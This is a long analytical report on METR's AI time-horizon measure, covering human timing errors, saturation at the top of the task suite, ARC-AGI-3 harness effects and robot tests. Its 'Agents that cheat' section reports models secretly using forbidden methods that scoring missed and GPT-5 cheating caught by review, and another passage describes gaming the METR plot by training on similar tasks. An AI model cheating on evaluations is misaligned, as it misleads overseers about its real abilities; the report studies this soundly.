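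Temperature illustrates the missing property, a true zero. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 40, so Celsius is an interval scale, and we can ask whether warming is getting faster. But 2 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 1 degree, because the zero is arbitrary. "Twice as hot" is meaningful only on a scale with a true zero, such as Kelvin, which is called a ratio scale.

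Exam marks have a true zero and equal steps, but only as a count of correct answers. A pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in mathematics is probably better at it than one who gets 4, but not necessarily 50% better. A test can rank people even if its scores are only loosely related to their ability, but the relationship must be very close to measure the size of the gap between them. Times over 100 metres are that closely related to sprinting speed, since someone who takes twice as long is about half as fast. In football, by contrast, Lewis notes that faster players are better, other things being equal, but a player's ability isn't proportional to their speed.

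AI benchmarks can usually show that one model is better than another, but the importance of a given gain depends on the job. Nearly all the value of an autopilot may lie in removing the last fraction of a percent of errors, while in scientific discovery even an occasional success could be extremely valuable.

More elaborate statistics don't solve this. In the ECI's formula, with the slope set to 1, a rise in score from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. These steps are equal because the researchers chose a logistic curve. Lewis points out that a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, fits the benchmark data about equally well and would space the models differently. He considers this a fairly small problem. A larger one is that researchers keep designing new benchmarks to separate the newest models, so the measure changes along with the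 models.

Lewis uses this to question the acceleration that Epoch AI found in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Many new benchmarks at that time tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, and benchmarks released since then have separated models of similar ability about 1.5 times more sharply on average. METR's suite has a similar change in task type, from single actions that take a few seconds to the longer HCAST tasks. Small improvements matter more on long tasks. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 99% to 99.5%, its chance of completing one step hardly changes, but its chance of completing 100 steps in a row rises from 37% to 61%. Steady progress could therefore look like a sudden acceleration in both Epoch's and METR's measures, so their agreement would be only weak evidence that the acceleration was real. He calls the evidence for this explanation far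 from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit it too.

### The same horizons on two axes

The choice of axis alone can change how progress looks. The table uses METR's horizon estimates to show how high each model would appear on two charts, both with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. The linear axis starts at zero and gives every hour the same height, while the logarithmic axis starts at GPT-2's two seconds and gives every doubling the same height.

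| Model | 50% time horizon | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 0.5% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 8% | 75% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 17% | 82% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 30% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 44% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 100% | 100% |

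On the linear chart, the line is almost flat until 2025 and then rises steeply. More than half of its height comes from the last step, between two versions of the same model. On the logarithmic chart, almost half of the height comes before GPT-4, and the last step adds only 8%. Both charts plot task length accurately, but neither shows which spacing matches the growth in ability.

Lewis makes the same point with the share of METR's tasks that each model completes. That share has risen roughly linearly, at a faster rate since 2024, and each additional 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. The same results can therefore be described as steady gains on a test or as exponential growth in task length.

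Lewis argues that the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. An adult can recall a multiplication table almost instantly, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer a doctoral exam question that a mathematics student could answer quickly. Few people would say that the student is thousands of times better at mathematics. Research on how long people take to answer test questions similarly finds that differences in ability multiply the time needed instead of adding a fixed amount. If Lewis is right, AI ability could be growing steadily, and the exponential curve would come from how human working time rises with difficulty.

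Reading the linear chart as a measure of ability leads to strange results. Lewis uses horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, slightly less than the figure in the table, and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. The gain is 426 minutes, so on this reading one update improved AI more than the whole history of computing up to Opus 4.5. He admits that this comparison may be unfair, because Opus 4.6 was above the trend and its horizon is very uncertain. But when any quantity grows exponentially, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Dividing every horizon by a constant to allow for messy work or higher success rates doesn't help, because the relative sizes of the steps stay the same.

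His argument doesn't show that progress is slow. Citing the ECI's gentler line as proof of modest progress is the same mistake as citing METR's steep line as proof of rapid progress.

### The reply that hours have a meaning outside the test

The best reply to Lewis is that people who have never seen the test can understand an hour of human work, but not a unit on the ECI. Nguyen and Fithian call this use of an outside scale the key idea of METR's chart, and compare it to systems that rate how difficult a text a pupil can read. Employers pay for work by the hour and managers plan projects in days. If agents could complete one-hour tasks last year and can complete ten-hour tasks now, the tasks are ten times longer, whatever anyone thinks ability is.

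This reply successfully defends claims about task length. It also defends forecasts of when horizons will reach a week or a month, since those forecasts are stated in hours from start to finish. What an agent with a one-month horizon could do in practice is a separate question, and people who choose that threshold as the point when AI becomes transformative need to argue for that choice.

The reply works less well as a defence of claims about ability. Doublings of the horizon are equal gains only if each doubling of human time makes tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. The relation was strong overall and close to a straight line over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and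 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Outside that band, the logarithmic chart is a reasonable picture of how agents have improved on METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's own estimates of ability, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. This supports part of Lewis's argument, because it means the straight line on METR's chart is very close to a plot of steadily rising test ability. But their estimates also use a logistic curve, which treats equal changes in the odds of success as equal steps. The estimates show that human time and test difficulty rise together over most of the range, but they can't show that either is proportional to general ability. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to assume that the relation will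 continue for tasks longer than the 30-hour maximum in METR's suite.

The evidence that the horizon measures economic usefulness is weak, even in software. Lewis considers this interpretation as one more way to defend the exponential trend, since an agent that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as productive. But Lewis notes that as horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies first found that AI made programmers about 20% slower and later, with many caveats, about 20% faster. Kwa adds that, for reasons he still doesn't know, the price of a job had no correlation with how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from paid freelance programming jobs.

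"Autonomy is growing exponentially" is therefore not a claim that the chart can support, because nobody has a scale for autonomy. Claims that agents can now do a particular kind of work, at a particular length and success rate, avoid the problem. The broad reading, METR's reading and the critics' reading disagree about several factual questions of this kind, and the broad reading needs most of the answers to be favourable:

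- Do human completion times predict which tasks agents find hard? METR thinks they do so well enough on its technical tasks, while Witkin thinks the timings are too poor to use.
- Do simple, short tasks that defeat agents become rarer as horizons grow? METR expects abilities to remain uneven compared with people's.
- Do horizons at a 99% success rate grow as fast as horizons at 50%? METR expects a similar trend but can't measure it, while Naam sees a serious gap in reliability.
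- How much worse do agents do when the goal is vague and no program can check the result? All sides expect some loss. They disagree about whether it shrinks as horizons grow.
- Do horizons in other fields double about as often as in software? METR found similar growth in the fields it examined.
- Does the work that AI companies can hand to agents grow in step with test results? Naam's case depends on the answer being no.
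- Are agents getting better at choosing problems and judging results, as well as at finishing assigned tasks? METR's chart alone can't settle this.
- Will horizons keep doubling at lengths of weeks and months, and will the measure still work there? Kwa defends METR's projection to one month but considers predictions about the effects of longer horizons very uncertain.

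## How well human completion times measure difficulty

METR states the time horizon in hours of human work. That makes sense only if METR times people accurately and if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI agents. Both are roughly true. The human times contain some large errors, but most of these affect the length of the horizons far more than their growth rate.

### How METR times people

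For most tasks, METR times contractors and tells them to finish as quickly as possible. It records their screens and voices to catch cheating, and Kwa and colleagues discarded attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools. Witkin counts 140 engineers who made 563 attempts for HCAST. He estimates that this left around three successful attempts per task, so one unusually slow person can change a task's measured length considerably, even though using the geometric mean limits the effect.

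Kwa and colleagues used the geometric mean of people's completion times because times on the same task tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicts agents' success better than the ordinary average. In METR's note on the limits of the measure, Kwa estimates that the ordinary average would have made task lengths about 25% longer.

METR paid contractors $50 to $100 an hour. Those who succeeded also received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the task's average completion time, and the fastest person received a further bonus of their full rate multiplied by that time. Witkin objects that hourly pay rewards slow work, since most people never get the speed bonus. For an engineer on $100 an hour doing a task that takes four hours on average, an extra hour of work earns $100, while the speed bonus is $400. With four people competing, an average engineer has a one-in-four chance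 of winning the bonus, so it is worth $100 to them on average, and the two incentives roughly cancel.

Kwa and colleagues instead report that contractors could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up, and moving on to a task they were more likely to finish. The pay scheme may therefore have caused more needless failures than slow successes, although neither source compares the contractors' times with those of engineers paid a fixed fee.

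METR also measures human completion time differently across the scale. For the shortest tasks, its own employees used a web app that started timing after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they answered. On the RE-Bench research problems, people had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could. They could use AI tools, which may have raised the scores that agents have to match. On HCAST tasks, the time includes reading the instructions. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

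METR's researchers estimate some task lengths from similar tasks or from staff members' test runs. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the task lengths in TH1.1, or about 66 of 228, are such expert estimates. Measured times are scarcest among the longest tasks. METR had timed people on 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, and on only 5 of 31 in TH1.1. METR also revised its time estimates for 26 tasks when it built TH1.1.

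### Contractors and maintainers

METR's task lengths assume that the person doing the task is new to the project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on five real problems that the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories had already fixed in the course of their work. METR asked outside contractors to fix the same problems, and the maintainers graded the solutions as they would review a colleague's code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers had.

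One problem was a plotting script that crashed because it could not find a file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both solutions were good enough to use unchanged. In another problem, some resampling code did not reweight runs, and the description was little more than a sentence saying so. A maintainer needed 20 minutes to fix it. A contractor took 113, and that solution still needed small corrections before the maintainers could accept it.

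Kwa and colleagues also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on these problems. The agents did worse than expected from the maintainers' times, but about as well as expected from the contractors' times. On the resampling problem, for example, all three scored zero in every run. The closer match with contractors' times supports METR's choice of contractors as the standard, though five problems is a small sample.

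If contractors generally took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes, and a 27-hour task would take 1.5 to 5.5 hours. The ratio probably shrinks on longer tasks, since a contractor has to learn the code only once. It was about 16 on the plotting problem and 6 on the longer resampling problem, which fits that explanation, but two problems are far too few to confirm it.

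### What to do with failed attempts

METR leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, partly because it would need many more attempts to work out how human success depends on time spent. Kwa and colleagues also thought that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom, interruptions or lack of subject expertise.

Leaving out failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in four hours and two others give up after eight. METR would record four hours. People's success rates on the longer tasks are often below 50%, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the recorded lengths are too short. If so, METR may be underestimating both how capable the best models are and how fast they are improving.

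Kwa and colleagues also used their method to measure the contractors' time horizon. It should have been around eight hours, since METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, but it came out at about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider this artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses the human failures to estimate the length of the longest tasks on which an AI is at least as reliable as METR's contractors. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Much of the difference may come from the slopes of the two success curves. People's success also falls as tasks get longer, but more slowly than the agents' does. If the human curve is three-quarters as steep as the agents', each doubling of the 50% horizon moves the point where the curves cross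 by four doublings. The faster rate therefore depends heavily on how steeply human success declines, which is the part of METR's data that boredom and the pay scheme probably distorted most.

### Why the trend is more reliable than the level

If every human completion time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too. Each model's horizon would still be the same multiple of the previous model's, so the doubling time would be correct. The doubling time would be wrong only if the percentage error were larger for long tasks than for short ones, or the reverse. The table shows how different errors would affect the rise in horizon from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026.

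| Error in the human times | Corrected horizon, March 2025 | Corrected horizon, November 2026 | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 27 hours | 4.2 months |
| All times are double the true figure | 30 minutes | 13.5 hours | 4.2 months |
| Only the longest times are double the true figure | 1 hour | 13.5 hours | 5.3 months |
| Only the longest times are two-thirds of the true figure | 1 hour | 40.5 hours | 3.7 months |

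In a reanalysis published on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler measured how much such errors could matter in METR's data. METR's method treats the length of each task as known exactly. ErnestScribbler treated it as uncertain, allowing for the small number of attempts, the failures, and the tasks that no one had completed, and then carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time.

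The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so a one-hour horizon became 77 to 88 minutes. ErnestScribbler also tested a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people on the same task, as if METR's contractors were all unusually slow or all unusually fast. This raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a one-hour horizon could be anywhere from 26 minutes to 2 hours and 18 minutes.

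A factor of 2.3 is a large error for anyone deciding which tasks to give an agent today, but it matters less for a forecast because it amounts to 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it changes the date at which agents reach a given horizon by about four months. With the original seven-month doubling time, the change is about eight months.

As Witkin pointed out, METR's confidence intervals ignore the uncertainty in the human times. When ErnestScribbler included it, the intervals around the models' horizons grew by only 14%. Kwa and colleagues had found a similar result when they multiplied each task's length by a random factor. Witkin also argued that proper intervals for the human times would be enormous. That may be true for any one task, but errors on different tasks partly cancel out when METR fits a curve to all of them. His other complaint was that METR recruited an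 unrepresentative group of people. Errors of that kind don't cancel out, and the factor of 2.3 is a better guide to how much they could matter.

Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a bias that might change the doubling time but that ErnestScribbler could not test for. In that case, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and horizons are growing faster than METR's figures suggest, as in the last row of the table. Witkin's argument about specialists implies the opposite error, that the times for long tasks are too long. The two maintainer comparisons are weak evidence against him, since the maintainer's advantage was smaller on the longer problem. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for the bias, but even those data could not settle the matter for the many long tasks whose times are only estimates.

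### Whether longer tasks are harder for agents

A useful measure of difficulty must predict which tasks agents fail, and human completion times do this well across the original suite. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate.

That strong result depends partly on the enormous range of task lengths, from one second to 30 hours. Almost any measure of effort would separate picking a file name from writing graphics-processor code. Length can be much less informative within a narrower range. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. They point out that if one agent's horizon is much longer than another's, it should succeed much more often on tasks whose lengths fall between the two horizons. That doesn't happen when both horizons are within this band.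 A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon at tasks of any length.

The recordings suggest that time spent reading instructions may be one cause. If reading takes up a quarter of one ten-minute task and three-quarters of another, the total times are a poor measure of how hard the work itself is.

Roughly three of the four doublings between GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon were inside this flat stretch, so part of that growth was probably easier to achieve. The growth from one hour to 27 hours took place entirely above that range, so the flat stretch can't explain it.

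Individual tasks also differ a good deal in ways that length doesn't measure. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if length were all that mattered about a task, an agent's repeated runs would all succeed or all fail for about 60% of agent-task pairs. In METR's data, this happened for 83% of pairs, so the all-or-nothing pattern in many of GPT-5's results is common among other models too.

### Readings near the top of a suite

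Cotra gives the results behind the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of about 12. The suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved four of them reliably and another ten some of the time, leaving only five that it never solved.

METR calculates the interval from random samples of its tasks, and some samples contain few of the tasks the model failed. In those samples, the fitted curve falls to 50% only at very long task lengths. As a result, the upper end of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower end. The upper end is also more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, which takes 30 hours, so it comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from results at that length.

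Adding more short tasks would reveal almost nothing about where Opus 4.6's limit lies. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, notes that the model succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes. In reply, LawrenceC, who works at METR, agreed that the model's horizon was beyond what TH1.1 could measure accurately, but said that differences between models are generally significant because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every model.

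METR had a similar problem in 2025, when the best models had shorter horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite then had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for those models. Solving one more of these tasks raised a model's success rate in that range by about 7 percentage points, so a company that trained its models on similar tasks could noticeably lengthen their horizons.

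Adding long tasks makes the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval was 4.4 times the estimate on the original suite and 2.3 times on TH1.1, which had about twice as many tasks of eight hours or more. But timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive. Having two people each complete 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original paper combined. Suitable tasks are also hard to design. METR and Epoch AI built a suite of long programming tasks called MirrorCode, but LawrenceC reports that it was less representative than hoped, and that models seemed to have solved part of it before it was finished.

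METR considers TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so a reading of 20 hours on that suite is best treated as evidence that the agent is near the top of the scale, not as grounds for ranking it below one with a reading of 30 hours.

The exact lengths of the longest tasks had a modest effect on horizons measured with TH1.1. In a March research note on modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that capping task lengths at eight hours would reduce 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. These lengths will matter more as agents' horizons move further past eight hours. Human completion time is also less clearly defined for work that takes weeks, because people usually divide such work among a team. Cotra reports a colleague's suggestion that the calendar time a large team needs might be a better measure of difficulty.

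### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass a task without doing the work. One RE-Bench problem requires it to build a text-prediction model without using certain standard operations. Kwa and colleagues found that models sometimes used the forbidden methods indirectly, in ways the scoring program could not detect. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

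METR now uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff flag others by hand. Several people then check these runs before METR decides how to score them.

Kwa and colleagues judged that cheating did not meaningfully affect their original results. METR's results page gives no figure for later models, but we can use the formula for the success curve to estimate how much undetected cheating would lengthen a horizon. The agent in the earlier worked example has a true horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. Suppose undetected cheating raises its success rate on two-hour tasks from 50% to 55%, and raises its odds of success at other lengths by the same factor. Its measured horizon would then be about 2.5 hours. If the rate rose to 60%, the measured horizon would be 3.2 hours. Missing the cheating in one run out of ten could therefore lengthen the measured horizon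 by 60%, more than counting the failed human attempts does.

Scoring every detected cheat as a failure can understate an agent's horizon, because an agent that exploits a flaw might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. The real horizon lies between the estimate that counts cheats as failures and the one that counts them as successes. This range widens as the agent cheats more often. Estimates for long tasks are affected most because there are so few of these tasks. Only 19 take more than eight hours, so one with an exploitable flaw makes up about 5% of the evidence at that length.

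## Short tasks that agents still fail

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's measure. A month later it scored 0.5% on a set of small puzzle games, most of which take people a few minutes. Whether this result refutes METR's measure depends on what the time horizon is supposed to mean.

### What a single failure refutes

METR claims only that agents succeed less often, on average, as the tasks in its suite get longer. Failing one short task is consistent with that trend, though it does show that an agent can't do everything below its horizon.

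METR's success curve predicts some failures on short tasks. With a 27-hour horizon and the slope of 0.6 from the earlier worked example, an agent would fail about one ten-minute task in 80. Refuting the claim about averages would require many short tasks of METR's kind on which agents do no better than on long ones. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern among tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes, but not across the whole suite.

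METR's suite doesn't include puzzle games or household chores, so failures on them don't change the software trend. They do count against reading that trend as a measure of general autonomy, because a generally autonomous agent would have to handle such tasks, and even rare failures can stop it from finishing a job. If a job has 20 short steps, each with a 3% chance of being something the agent can't do at all, the agent could finish only 54% of such jobs, and retrying the others wouldn't help.

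### Tasks of the same length

Of METR's tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed a third, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, someone who knew only that a task was in this band would give it a 50% chance of success. After one successful run, the chance of success on the next run of the same task would be 83%, and after one failed run it would be 17%. About two-thirds of the variation in results would come from differences between tasks, and a third from luck on a particular run. Within such a narrow band, a single trial is therefore a much better guide to whether GPT-5 will succeed on a task than the task's length is.

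Different models also tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' results. Task length explains part of this correlation, since every model does worse on long tasks. But Kwa and colleagues also report that tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models.

Success rates differed even more between two robot tests in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to the Chinese technology report *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026). A person could do either in seconds. Fitting the puzzle piece needs much finer control of contact and force, which human completion time doesn't measure because adults have practised it all their lives.

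### The ARC-AGI-3 puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the most prominent recent example of short tasks that capable agents fail, a set of puzzle games on which Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment to learn how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge is of little help.

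Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. "Humans can solve 100%" therefore means only that some people solved each game, so a typical person might not solve them all.

The score also depends on how many actions the AI takes. For each finished level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions gets 25% for the level. Since the foundation stops a run at about five times the human number, every finished level earns roughly 4% or more. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, so it finished at most about an eighth of the levels, counting later levels more heavily. The best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored lower.

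Some of that failure came from the test set-up. Researchers at Duke University built a harness, which is software that connects a model to a task and manages the model's memory. With the harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that hand-built harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games and left them out of its official results.

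OpenAI found a more general problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older history instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

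Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model reached 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning in the same way. With the adapted harness, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. On its lowest reasoning setting, it scored 96.7% with the adapted harness and 35.2% with the standard one, so keeping earlier reasoning mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

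In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It reached that score with the adapted harness. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

The adapted figure of 99.9% is the fairer one to compare with time horizons, because METR also chooses a scaffold that suits each model, and people playing the games don't forget their reasoning after every move. Critics prefer the standard figure of 70.3%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that OpenAI declared the arrival of artificial general intelligence based on the adapted one. The standard figure is useful because it measures how well a model decides what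 to write down for later. Even that figure is well above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester on the easier public games.

ARC-AGI-3 is therefore no longer an example of a task that people find easy but the best agents fail, though it was a good one for about five months. During 2026 the longest time horizons only slightly more than doubled, from 12 to 27 hours, while scores on these puzzles rose from near zero to full marks. No one could have predicted the failure in March or the success in November from METR's chart.

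### Handling everyday objects

By late November, the short tasks that agents most clearly failed were physical. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. Artificial Analysis then tested the model ten times, with a new room, lighting and layout each time.

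GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded most often, in 61 of 100 attempts, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. It succeeded in every attempt at three tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrives on a conveyor. On the other seven, it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put only five dishes in the rack. As with GPT-5's software tasks, the average combines tasks that an agent always completes with tasks that it never completes.

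Real robots are harder to control. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was also the first model to tie a knot and to unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in another test with real robots, the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. Agents are far slower than people at these tasks, although they are usually several times faster at software tasks.

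It is harder to say which ability is missing. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes an October comparison in which four leading models beat a specialised robot controller at understanding space and following instructions, but did worse at opening doors and pouring. Spatial reasoning by itself is therefore no longer a good example of a weakness, but the models still have difficulty turning it into movement. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only when the prompt mentioned the handles.

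Perception was also a weakness, because noise in the camera images lowered the scores of all four models. Memory mattered as much as it did in the puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts tested when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without the record. In the other two, it kept repeating the same failed movement.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a large study, also found that the model often couldn't tell whether an action had worked and lost track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open. In simulations it could make up for many mistakes by trying again, and on one set of tasks its success rate roughly tripled when it could take ten times as many steps. Real robots often can't try again, because some mistakes, such as breaking a glass, can't be undone. These results are for models released before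 GPT-6.2 Astra, so some of the faults may since have been fixed.

Language models do well on some physical tasks. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 a set of robot-dog tasks that it could solve by writing code. On every task that at least one human team had completed, the model was at least ten times faster. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had found that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a trained controller. Results depend heavily on how much of the movement a separate controller handles.

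### A lasting gap or changing weak spots

These failures might come from a lasting gap in general ability. For example, language models may be unable to adapt quickly to unfamiliar situations or understand the physical world, however long their time horizons on software tasks become. The failures might instead come from weak spots that change as companies improve their models. The table shows how results on several tests of short tasks have changed.

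| Test | Earlier result | Latest result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 70.3% (November 2026) | *ARC-AGI-3*; Mowshowitz |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness | 99.9% (September 2026) | 100% (November 2026) | ARC Prize; TecStudio |
| 16 tasks with a two-armed robot | 19.6% (September 2026) | 41.2% (November 2026) | 量子位 |
| Simulated dishwasher loading | None | 5 dishes in 90 attempts, all models (November 2026) | Artificial Analysis |
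| Simulated laundry loading | None | No items loaded by any model (November 2026) | Artificial Analysis |

A near-zero score on a new test is weak evidence for a lasting gap, because designers often choose tasks that models fail. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the competition's report, describes an important characteristic of its tasks as being easy for people and hard for AI. Suppose agents failed 2% of all the brief tasks that people find easy. A designer who tried 10,000 such tasks would find about 200 failures and could build a test from them on which agents score zero. If agents improved until they failed only 0.2%, the designer would still find about 20 failures among 10,000 tasks.

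How long a test stays difficult for AI is more informative. Scores on the first ARC-AGI test, from 2019, stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series. The third test lasted less than half a year if the model could keep its reasoning. Models that worked out a game's rules also generally played it about as efficiently as people, though ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing far more actions even after it learned to finish the games. Roboticists have made similar mistakes. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, set household challenges for humanoids in September 2025, and that robots beat them in months.

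This record suggests that agents' weak spots change over time, but it doesn't show that growth in general ability alone removes them. Companies may be training models for one test after another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives some evidence of this for the earlier tests. In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the puzzles' colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned this colour code, so it had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training.

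The evidence from robotics is mixed. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that people tried GPT-6 Astra on robots after finding it unusually good at making 3D models, which suggests that a general gain in spatial reasoning carried over. Playground, which evaluates robot software, thinks companies are training models specifically for robots. It found that coding scores usually predict how well a language model controls robots, but GPT-6.2 Astra's rating was 362 points higher than its coding and general intelligence scores together would predict. On Playground's scale, a gap that large multiplies the odds of beating another model by about eight. Robot training could explain the gap, but so could better vision or spatial reasoning, and Playground says its results don't identify the cause.

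The best current evidence for a lasting gap is that some skills transfer poorly. In the study of GPT-6 Astra, examples of successful movements helped a great deal on similar tasks, but much less on tasks that differed more from the examples. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, calls the ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects many problems on open-ended work, which short puzzles with a fixed goal can't test.

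A better test would take a new random sample of short tasks from people's ordinary weeks every year, without first checking which ones models fail. If agents failed a shrinking share as their horizons grew, that would support the broad reading. If the share stayed the same while horizons grew tenfold, a lasting gap would be much more likely. Researchers could also build new kinds of puzzle in secret and test models that had no special training for them. High scores would show that the ability behind the ARC-AGI-3 result is general, while a sharp drop would suggest that companies had trained for the format.

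Evidence from robotics will come sooner. Playground calculates that the best system will finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks within a year if progress continues at its pace since September, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years. If models reach nine in ten and can also handle laundry and dishes they haven't practised on, physical control will have been another temporary weakness. If they reach nine in ten but still fail with unfamiliar objects, the gains will have come mostly from training for particular tasks.

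## What a 50% success rate leaves out

Anyone who wants to leave an agent alone for days needs better than even odds of success, so general autonomy depends on horizons at higher success thresholds, such as 80% or 99%. METR's data provide much less information about those horizons.

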